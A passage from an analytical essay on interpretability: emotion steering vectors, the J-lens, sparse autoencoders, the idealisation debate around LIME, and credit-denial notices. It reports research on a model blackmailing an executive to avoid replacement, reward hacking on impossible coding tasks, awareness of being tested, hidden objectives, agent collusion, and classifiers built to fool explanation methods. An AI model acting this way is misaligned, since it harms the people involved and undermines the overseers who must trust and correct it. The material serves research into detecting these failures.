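Human emotions also usually last longer than a sentence. To look for a lasting state, the researchers trained a probe on dialogues in which characters showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But the ordinary texts that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe would miss. The model might also look back at earlier tokens whenever the emotion becomes relevant, without keeping it active in between.

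### What steering changed

The most striking results come from two tests of bad behaviour. In the first, the model plays "Alex", an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The test checks whether the model blackmails him. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmailed anyone.

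The second test consists of programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. In one, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. It can cheat because the numbers in the test lists happen to be evenly spaced. The program can check a few numbers, assume the rest follow the pattern and apply a formula, which would give wrong answers on other lists. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

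These are the results when the added vector was 5% as long as an average activation:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Over seven programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering went from strongly away from "desperate" to strongly towards it.

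Damage to the model wouldn't easily explain why steering in opposite directions has opposite effects. But steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so part of the reduction may come from disrupting a complicated plan. Increases in blackmail are therefore better evidence for the label than decreases. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much a disturbance of that size changes the blackmail rate.

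A lower blackmail rate doesn't always mean better behaviour. When strongly steered towards "angry", the model told the whole company about the executive's affair, which left it nothing to use as blackmail.

The list task provides the best evidence that the "desperate" vector does more than add emotional language. Steering towards it raised cheating from 30% to 100%, yet the transcripts showed no clear signs of desperation. Steering away from "calm" did leave signs, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." But the "desperate" vector could still represent rashness rather than desperation. To test this, one could build a second vector from stories in which desperate characters behave honourably. If it increased cheating just as much, "desperate" would be a better label than "about to do something rash".

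In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. Activities that activated "blissful" tended to rate highly, and those that activated "hostile" tended to rate poorly. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's activation and the ratings predicted the effect of steering with that emotion (r = 0.85). However, the steering vectors were half as long as an average activation, ten times the strength in the table, so they may have put the model in states it doesn't normally enter.

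### "Functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions". They mean that it shows patterns of expression and behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and that representations of emotion concepts help produce these patterns. They stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience. Their claim contains two attributions, which need different evidence: that the model represents the concept of desperation, and that the Assistant, the character it plays in conversations, is in a state that works like desperation.

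A realist has good evidence that the vectors represent emotional situations. They carry information about those situations, and later layers respond to them. They also plausibly have the kind of history Shea's theory requires, since a model can predict human writing better if it tracks how a character feels. The evidence still lacks an error that occurs without intervention. Suppose the model treats a dangerous dose as safe while its "terrified" activation is low. If raising that activation corrects the reply, this would support the claim that the state had misrepresented the situation.

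The second attribution is harder to defend on a realist reading. A novelist can use the concept of desperation to work out what a character does next without being desperate. A realist may also require an emotion to belong to a particular subject and last for some time, but the experiments found neither a direction reserved for the Assistant nor a persistent state. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that it would be wrong to dismiss the vectors as "just" character simulation, because the model does its work by playing the Assistant. If the character's desperation leads to blackmail, the model still sends the email. This is a good reason to care about the vectors, but it doesn't show that anything is desperate in the realist's sense.

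A deflationist doesn't need to settle whether the model feels anything. The direction makes the model more likely to do what a desperate person might do, and "desperation" is a natural label because the model learned from text by and about people. "Functional emotion" is a reasonable name for this role, as long as nobody treats the name as further evidence of feeling.

For an instrumentalist, the "calm" vector is a mixed success. Steering towards it reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who were wrong. The researchers suggest monitoring models for surges of desperation or anger. Such a monitor would have to exclude the many cases where the model is only reading about someone else's despair.

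### Reading words that the model hasn't said

The second attribution relies on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses this method to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

Let h(ℓ,t) be the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and let h(final,t′) be the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian is a table that contains the gradient of each number in h(final,t′) with respect to each number in h(ℓ,t). The researchers average this table over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts:

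J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)]

To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J(ℓ), rescale the result and apply the model's own output weights W, which turn a last-layer activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J(ℓ)h)

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector.

Because the J-lens averages over texts, it can miss a quantity that the model uses in opposite ways in different contexts. Suppose an activation has two numbers. A small increase in the first raises the score of "France" at a rate of 2 in one text and 4 in another, so the average is 3. A small increase in the second raises the score at a rate of 5 in the first text and lowers it at a rate of 5 in the second, so the average is 0. The J-lens vector for "France" is then (3, 0), and the lens ignores the second number although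 it affects the score in both texts. The averaging is intentional, because the lens is meant to find concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words.

When asked to "count to five and introspect deeply", Sonnet 4.5 just counted to five, but the readout included "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". While the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed "21", then "42", then "49".

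The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few vectors, all in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of all such sums. The same numbers in the activation also carry everything else, so the J-space isn't a separate compartment of the network.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. This fits the idea that most processing happens outside the J-space. But the share of variance doesn't measure how much the J-space matters, and that share also depends on how many vectors one allows.

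### A Spanish passage that the model calls French

Neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 reads a passage in Spanish. The researchers swap the activation's values along the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" and leave the rest unchanged. When asked which language the passage is in, the model now answers "French". It also gives "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for that language's word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the currency before the euro. But when it only has to continue the passage, it still writes in Spanish.

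So the network has at least two states that depend on the passage's language. It uses one to answer questions and another to keep writing in Spanish. "The model thinks the passage is French" fits its answers but not its continuation, so it is more accurate to attribute the content "French" to the state the researchers changed than to the whole model.

The swap also doesn't just force out one word, since "Bonjour" and "franc" are not the words the researchers swapped in. But the model could still produce these answers without a step of inference. Neel Nanda, who leads research on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses this possibility for capital cities. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", in which case replacing "France" would change the answer by simple addition. He thinks this is unlikely in Sonnet 4.5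 because, in the middle layers, swapping the country worked significantly better than swapping the capital, as one would expect if the model had not yet computed the capital.

The researchers also removed the strongest J-space components. The model kept most of its basic abilities but became worse at tasks that require flexible reasoning.

A more precise removal shows that the same word in a readout can have different roles at different layers. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country it implied or a different country. Removing the "France" vector from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers had little effect when the model had to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different one.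 In the later layers, "France" seems to be a word the model is about to say, while in the earlier layers it also helps the model avoid saying "France" when instructed to.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda separates four claims that are easy to run together:

- The scientific claim is that the model has a "cognitive space" where it stores some intermediate results. He is persuaded.
- The methodological claim is that the J-lens finds this space, and does so better than an older method that applies W directly to h. He accepts this too.
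- The pragmatic claim is that the lens is useful, for instance to somebody investigating why a model misbehaved. He is somewhat persuaded.
- The philosophical claim is that the space resembles the "global workspace" that, on Dehaene and Naccache's theory, makes information available throughout the brain. He takes no strong view.

With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, using a lens averaged over only 25 texts.

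| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which concept the model reports | Weak effect in the right direction |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts in other languages | Replicated |
| Combining two facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a line of poetry | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Did not replicate |

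Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He suggests that the failures may be due to experimental mistakes, Qwen being a weaker model, or the facts being too easy. This is plausible, but the interventions on multi-step reasoning, which he had found the most compelling evidence in Sonnet 4.5, had the worst results in Qwen. For now, there is better evidence across models that the lens finds concepts a model can report than that it finds the steps of silent reasoning.

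### From a word to a thought

When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 fabricated search results, the readout contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection", though the reply didn't necessarily mention any of this. "Injection" probably refers to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. These words alone don't show that the model secretly knew the results were fake.

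But a readout is a list of words, and "fake" could be part of several thoughts. The model might have concluded that the results are fake, be considering the possibility, or have ruled it out. To tell these apart, one could give it suspicious results along with proof that they are genuine. If "fake" remained just as prominent, the word would be a poor guide to the model's conclusion. One could also swap "fake" for "genuine" and check whether the model starts to rely on the results, not just whether it describes them differently.

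Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, raise the related problem that the J-lens has a vector for each token, but tokens don't correspond one-to-one with concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may have separate vectors although they mean the same thing, while "sheepdog" may have none. A model might also distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to, which no single token would show. Butlin and colleagues therefore distinguish the J-space from the representations that play this role in the model, which the J-space may capture only in part.

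Butlin and colleagues also ask how much unity the evidence supports. A model could have a *set* of representations that it can report and reason with. These could form a single *stream*, in which earlier contents shape later ones through shared mechanisms. The stream could also be a *workspace*, which broadcasts the same information to many specialised modules. Talk of a model's train of thought assumes at least a stream. They find strong evidence for the set, suggestive evidence for the stream, and no evidence yet of the modules. They note that the lens selects directions for their effects on later words, so wide influence alone doesn't show that those directions belong to one system.

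Dehaene and Naccache are more impressed, but they list tests that were missing when they first read the work. One is to show a model the same image at increasing contrast and check whether a concept enters the J-space suddenly or gradually. Gurnee and colleagues later added a similar analysis, in which early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous and later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache also want to know whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. That test matters for interpreting "fake", because a passing suspicion and a firm conclusion could put the same word at the top of the list.

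Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives, partly because of errors in the method and partly because people will misinterpret it. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) reports words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the readouts of 86 of 100 AI agents given instructions to collude, but also in 33 of the same 100 agents given honest instructions. If 1 agent in 100 colluded, fewer than 3% of alarms based on these words would be correct. Some of the false alarms might even come from accurate readings, since an honest agent that checks an audit has to think about misrepresentation without intending to deceive anyone.

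Interventions on such words are also hard to interpret. In the blackmail test, the readout sometimes contained "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could make the model behave badly. The model might have behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Nanda notes that the removal also makes the model less likely to write words like "fake", and that what it has written affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the model had not blackmailed anyone even when it never mentioned a test.

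A result from Nanda's own team needs the same caution. After ambiguous sentences, the Qwen readout often contained Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean?" Steering the model away from these tokens made it miss more puns, but removing them had little effect, and they also appeared after gibberish. They may therefore indicate only confusion, rather than an unspoken question about what the sentence meant. Nanda calls the results preliminary.

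### How much "thinking" the evidence supports

An instrumentalist can already use the J-lens to get new ideas about a model's behaviour. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of prompt injection as an explanation for the model's response to the fabricated results, but the readout suggests it directly. He considers the lens less useful for confirming a hypothesis and would like more data on its reliability.

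A deflationist can say that the model is "thinking of French" when a state makes it ready to say "French" and also affects its answers to related questions. The way the lens is built supports only the claim about readiness, and only on average, so the effect on related answers has to be tested with a swap in the particular case. The Spanish passage meets this standard because the swap changed more than the name of the language. If it had changed only the name, "ready to say 'French'" would have been a better description.

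The Spanish passage also nearly meets a realist's standard. The state carries information about the language, and the model uses it to answer questions. After the swap, the state is wrong about the passage and the answers are wrong in the matching way. A case where the model misidentified the language by itself would test error better. "This passage is in Spanish" explains the original answers about greetings and currency better than "the word 'Spanish' is ready" does. The evidence for "fake" is much weaker, because several thoughts would explain the readout equally well.

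The same is true of a case that sounds more like an emotion. When the researchers wrote the start of a reply for the model, committing it to an option it would not have chosen, "BUT" appeared in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as an internal objection that the model does not voice, but the model went along with the reply and didn't argue for the option it had preferred. Butlin and colleagues find the evidence striking but point out that thinking of something as bad doesn't itself feel bad. Even "objection" may be too strong, since "BUT" could just register that the reply differs from what the model would have written. The case for calling it an objection would be better if strengthening "BUT" made the model take back the choice, while strengthening other words of contrast didn't.

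## Can an explanation succeed without being literally true?

Some attributions are false if taken literally, and the people who use them know this. For example, LIME describes a network near one input as a linear formula, though the network is almost never linear there.

A one-variable example shows how a false description can still be a good one. Near x = 3, the straight line 6x − 9 approximates the curve x². At x = 3.1, the line gives 9.6 and the true value is 9.61, but at x = 5 the line gives 21 and the true value is 25. The error is (x − 3)², so someone who can tolerate an error of 0.25 can use the line only between 2.5 and 3.5.

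The line can also mislead about direction. At x = −1, it rises as x increases, but x² falls. Which line is best also depends on the purpose. Between 2.5 and 3.5, the line 6x − 8.875 is never wrong by more than 0.125, half the other line's largest error there, although at x = 3 it gives 9.125 instead of 9.

### Falsehoods that help

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that much of science succeeds without being literally true. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she discusses the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). The law ignores the attraction between molecules. Physicists can make it as precise as they like by adding terms for the forces between molecules, but they still use the simple version.

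Scientists use the ideal gas law partly because it is easier to calculate with than the longer equation that accounts for forces between molecules. Elgin thinks a better reason is that the simple law's success at low pressure, where the extra terms are close to zero, shows that those forces hardly matter there. Someone who had only the longer equation would have to work out which terms to ignore. She concludes that scientists may, and in fact ought to, leave such details out, because they can hide a pattern. For example, the same pair of equations describes how the numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall together and how the numbers of predatory lenders and needy borrowers do, a similarity that an accurate account of how rabbits breed would not help anyone notice.

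The film classifier's weights and the arithmetic that uses them describe it completely, but nobody would learn from reading them that negators reverse the score of the next word. Readers could learn this from the formula v = s(1 − 2n), even if the real component's output sometimes differed from the formula's value by a few per cent.

Critics of Elgin reply that people understand the truth that molecular forces make little difference at low pressure, and that the false assumption is just a convenient way to express it. The dispute matters for theories of understanding but less for assessing attributions, because on both views the explanation succeeds only if the forces really are negligible.

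Elgin also accepts that an inaccuracy can be helpful for one purpose and misleading for another. An economist forecasting car sales can treat buyers as perfectly rational because their quirks cancel out, but a psychologist studying why teenage boys like flashy cars can't.

### LIME as an idealised model

Critics say that methods like LIME only rationalise a network's decisions. They argue that the explaining model probably provides little understanding, because it calculates something different from the network and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, since the ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and makes imperfect predictions, yet still helps us understand them.

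Fleisher looks for three benefits that idealisations bring to science, and finds all of them in LIME:

- Simplification. People can follow a short linear formula but not a large network.
- Flagging. The gas law sets the effect of molecular forces to zero, which tells a physicist that they don't matter here. LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that made no important difference.
- Focus. Vampire bats feed other bats that have failed to find blood. A model of how this habit evolved assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Chance and sexual reproduction do affect real bats, but leaving them out reveals the long-run payoff from sharing. Similarly, LIME leaves out the effects of large changes to an application, because applicants are more likely to make small ones.

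These benefits are evidence, but not proof, that a distortion is a useful idealisation, since a mistaken model can also be simple. Fleisher would judge an explanation by the standards used for other scientific models, such as whether its predictions come true. He concedes that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present, because the methods disagree and can be fooled, but he claims that nothing in principle stops them from providing understanding.

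The comparison with physics seems weakest on flagging. A physicist knows that molecular forces exist, so reads the zero correctly. An applicant who sees a zero next to "savings" can't tell whether the model doesn't use savings, whether only a large change in them would matter, or whether LIME has missed an interaction. For the OR network at (1,1), LIME using mostly nearby copies gives each input a score of only 0.1, although the output of 1 depends on at least one of them being present.

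### When a distortion misleads

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the 2021 model treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. Both models contain falsehoods, but the Dutch model's falsehood changed the answer to a question people were using it to settle.

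Sullivan's framework for "separating idealizations from deceptive explanations" starts with the purpose of an explanation. The next steps are to identify what kind of idealisation the method makes, what would justify it, how to test it, and what users will take the explanation to mean. An explanation can be deceptive in this sense without anyone intending to deceive. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, likewise traces some deceptive explanations to technical limitations, human biases and organisational priorities.

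For the test, Sullivan considers three rules:

- Map: the explaining model gives the same output as the original for every input.
- Elimination: removing any of the input features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the original model's decision unchanged.
- Probability: one of the other rules holds often enough, for instance in 95% of cases.

Elimination is a strict test because it covers every combination of the supposedly irrelevant features. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant, and the explanation lists only debt. The applicant also has savings, which add 2 points, and a missed payment, which subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so debt passes a test of sufficiency. But removing only the missed payment adds 2 points, and if that reverses the decision, the explanation fails elimination. A list of every input feature would pass automatically, so the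 rule also needs a preference for short lists.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. They don't satisfy the map rule, and in one 2019 comparison the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knows of no existing test for elimination, but a 2020 attack by Slack and others suggests that the methods would not pass one reliably. Slack and others built classifiers that discriminated on real people's data but followed a harmless rule when they recognised the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use. The explanations could then hide the input that mattered most. They described reasonably well how the classifier treated the copies, but users wanted to know how it treated real people.

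Even an exactly true statement can be part of a misleading explanation. "You would have got the loan if you had earned £3,000 more" can be exactly true because it comes from running the bank's own model. But many such statements may be true of one applicant, and choosing one suggests that the others matter less. A bank could always choose income and never mention the postcode. Sullivan therefore counts this choice as an idealisation too.

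The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the whole approach for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This follows for what Rudin calls an explanation, a second model meant to copy most of the first one's behaviour, but not for narrower claims. For example, the claim that deleting "not" raises the film classifier's output by exactly 0.7 is true, even though it doesn't replace the classifier.

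Rudin adds that if an explaining model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can't trust any of them. The overall percentage can mislead. Suppose a bank's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. The explanation "the model approves everyone" agrees with the model 90% of the time, but it is wrong about all the refused applicants, who are the ones who would ask for an explanation. However, the bank can check whether the two models agree on a given applicant, much as an engineer can check that the pressure is low enough for the gas law.

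A more serious problem is that two models can make the same predictions from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal record. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could then match most of the predictions and still be false about how COMPAS makes them. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

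These arguments suggest that an acceptable idealisation should meet the following conditions:

- Somebody has stated its purpose, the cases it covers and how much error is tolerable.
- What it leaves out or distorts doesn't change the answer by more than that.
- The part that people will rely on is true.
- It has survived tests on new cases, and its users can tell when a case is outside its range.
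- Its users know that it is an idealisation, and roughly where.

The line 6x − 9 meets all of these conditions for someone who knows the error formula and stays between 2.5 and 3.5. The Dutch model violated the second condition. If Rudin is right about COMPAS, the explanation that mentions race violates the third. A LIME chart that is fine for the bank's engineers may violate the last condition when the bank sends it to an applicant.

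### A task, a simpler rival and new cases

On the instrumental reading, an attribution has to serve a purpose. Researchers can test whether it does by naming a task and comparing the attribution, on held-out cases, with the simplest method that might do the task equally well. Several teams tested SAEs this way in 2025.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and others, tested ways to detect and steer towards hundreds of concepts in two Gemma-2 models. For steering, another language model rated the text out of 2 for expressing the concept, following the instructions and reading fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, and steering with SAE features scored 0.17. For detection, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, SAE features scored about 0.70. Directions found by averaging, like Nguyen and colleagues' negation direction, scored about 0.94.

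The comparison wasn't quite even, because the averaged directions came from labelled examples of each concept, while the benchmark chose SAE features by their existing labels. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that many of those features respond to a concept without making the model produce it. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved by a factor of two to three and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. So part of the original failure came from the choice of features, not the SAEs.

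*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and others, compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including under conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets. To test whether this was more than luck, the researchers chose the best method for each dataset using only validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Including SAE probes did not consistently improve results on the test data. SAEs also helped reveal mislabelled examples and misleading clues in the datasets, but the researchers then found that simpler methods could do this too.

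In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request not in its training data. A probe limited to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE on more conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. Barez and colleagues now list "pragmatic interpretability", meaning work organised around such test tasks, as one of six orientations in the field.

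In all these tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they could collect examples of it and train a probe. SAEs have done better when researchers don't know which concept to look for. In 2025, Movva, Peng and others used them to generate hypotheses, such as why some headlines get more clicks. They trained an SAE on numerical summaries of the texts, picked the features that best predicted clicks, had a language model label these features, and tested the labels as hypotheses on new texts. On real datasets, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods based on language models, with far less computation.

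For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the features are the network's own units or whether another SAE would find the same ones. If a label like "asks a question" predicts clicks on new headlines, that supports the hypothesis about headlines, even if the label describes the feature badly.

Researchers can also test whether interpretability helps people find something that is really there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and others trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model exploited supposed errors in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered it, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did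 not.

SAEs helped some of the teams, and this result is often cited in their favour, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped. A larger test from 2026, AuditBench, used 56 models with planted behaviours and an AI agent as the investigator. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only generated varied prompts and collected the answers. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own also failed to help the agent, which suggests that an explanation can contain the right information in a form that the investigator can't use.

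### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

If an explanation is meant to help people decide, the natural test is to compare their decisions with and without it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes some results of such experiments as nonintuitive, and cites one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than other participants did when the estimates were good, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting large mistakes about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them, and found that pointing out the unusual details helped.

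Bansal, Wu and others (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People with advice did better than people or the system alone. Adding explanations, such as highlighted words, didn't improve their results any further than showing the system's confidence did. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

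That effect makes improved decisions hard to interpret. Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time, and that people who reject it always choose the opposite answer. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%. (The figures are invented.)

| | Advice right 80% of the time | Advice right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
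| Correct decisions without explanations | 76% | 70% |
| Correct decisions with explanations | 80% | 65% |

In the first column, the explanations seem to help, but equally persuasive random highlights could do the same by making people defer to a system that performs better than they do. Researchers should therefore include a group that sees meaningless explanations, and report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

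Explanations can reduce misplaced trust when they make advice easy to check. Vasconcelos and others found in 2023 that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer to a hard maze if the explanation made checking the route much easier than solving the maze. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference. A list of word scores doesn't usually make a model's verdict easier to check, since it shows which words the model responded to, not whether the verdict is correct.

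People can't be relied on to notice a bad explanation either. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to trust explanations too much, so a deceptive explanation can go unnoticed if it follows the usual advice on explaining AI, and they demonstrate this in a user study. In a 2020 experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people with a background in law and criminal justice judged a model that used race and gender. They were much more willing to trust the model when they saw an explanation that matched its predictions but mentioned only features correlated with race and gender.

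### Does success show that an explanation is true?

Success counts in favour of an explanation only to the extent that its rivals would have failed. The curve 12x − x² − 18 also has a value of 9 and a slope of 6 at x = 3, so the line 6x − 9 fits both this curve and x² equally well near that point. At 3.1, the curves give 9.59 and 9.61, and the line gives 9.60, which is wrong by 0.01 in both cases. Someone who used the line successfully near 3 would have good evidence about the slope there, but none about whether the curve bends up or down. The difference between the curves is obvious at 5, where they give 17 and 25.

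We can put the same reasoning in terms of probabilities. If an explanation and its rival both gave a result a probability of 0.9, the result shouldn't change anyone's preference between them. If the rival gave it only 0.3, the odds should shift by a factor of three towards the explanation.

For feature 331, the flips in French, Vietnamese and Chinese count against the label "the English word 'not'", which didn't predict them. But all the negated sentences contained an explicit marker of negation, so the flips fit both "negation" and "an explicit marker of negation, in any language".

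Any explanation of how a network works has rivals that give the same outputs, so comparing outputs cannot rule them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is "explanatorily faithful" if each of its intermediate steps also closely matches the model's activations at the corresponding layer, on a stated range of inputs. For example, the formula x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is behaviourally faithful to any network that calculates OR, but it is explanatorily faithful only to a network that also has the product x₁x₂ among its intermediate results.

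Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a network's learned structure contains an idealised explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. This is a realist view, but researchers still have to decide which step of the explanation corresponds to which activations. Sutter and colleagues showed that almost any algorithm can be made to match a network if the map between them is flexible enough. Still, the definition identifies evidence that practical success doesn't provide. A probe that detects harmful requests perfectly is a useful filter whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads.

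Failure on a practical task is also limited evidence. The 2025 results show that SAE features were worse than simple alternatives at steering and detection, but not that the features' labels were false. A true description of a network may be useless for a given job. The gas law, for example, is no less true of thin gases because it doesn't help engineers with high-pressure steam.

### Notices that tell people why they were refused credit

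Shanklin and colleagues note that the text of the US regulation on credit-denial notices requires the principal reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision, as do the purposes of the law behind it. A false explanation therefore can't serve this purpose of the notice, even if it is helpful in other ways.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application mainly because of the age of the car that would secure the loan. The bank's staff find this puzzling, and the notice gives "insufficient income" as the reason instead. The applicant takes a second job, reapplies and gets the loan. The notice was plausible and led to a good result, but it was false. It kept the applicant from learning that a newer car might have been enough, and from objecting that the car's age was a poor reason. Under the official commentary on the regulation, which uses this factor as its example, the creditor must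 disclose "age of automobile" if that was an actual reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

Fleisher, who defends idealisation elsewhere, agrees about this case. He distinguishes understanding how a system works from receiving a justification for how it treated you. A justification has to give the true reasons in a form the person can understand. A bank that gives an applicant a false reason fails to respect their right to an explanation.

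Average accuracy isn't enough either. If a method names the right reasons 90% of the time, a bank that sends 10,000 notices will misinform about 1,000 people, each of whom was owed the reasons for their own refusal. Sullivan makes a similar point about the probability rule. The rule may suit an engineer looking for faults in a model, but people affected by a decision may want the actual reason, not the most probable one.

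The notice can still simplify. The commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so a bank may leave out minor ones. It also accepts more than one way of choosing the main ones in a scoring system. The bank can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the figures are:

| | Income points | Debt points |
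|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 10 | 12 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 15 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 22 |

The applicant is 5 points short on income and 8 on debt compared with people who only just passed, so debt comes first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 15 and 10, so income comes first. Both orders are accurate because each ranks real shortfalls in things the system scored. Which to use depends on what the notice is for. The people who only just passed seem the better comparison for an applicant who wants to know how to qualify.

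Observational Shapley values can credit input features that the model doesn't use. These values may be informative in a study of who gets loans, but a notice that listed an unused feature as a reason for the bank's decision would be false, even if the feature predicted the bank's decisions well.

Interventional scores avoid that mistake but can still mislead, so the bank should check the notice by running the model again, for example after replacing the applicant's debt with the typical debt of people who passed. If the bank can't establish the reasons for a model's decisions well enough, it needs a different model. For decisions that deeply affect people's lives, Rudin proposes that nobody be allowed to use a black box without first proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, this rule would probably keep black boxes out of almost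 all such decisions. In Rudin's example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person.
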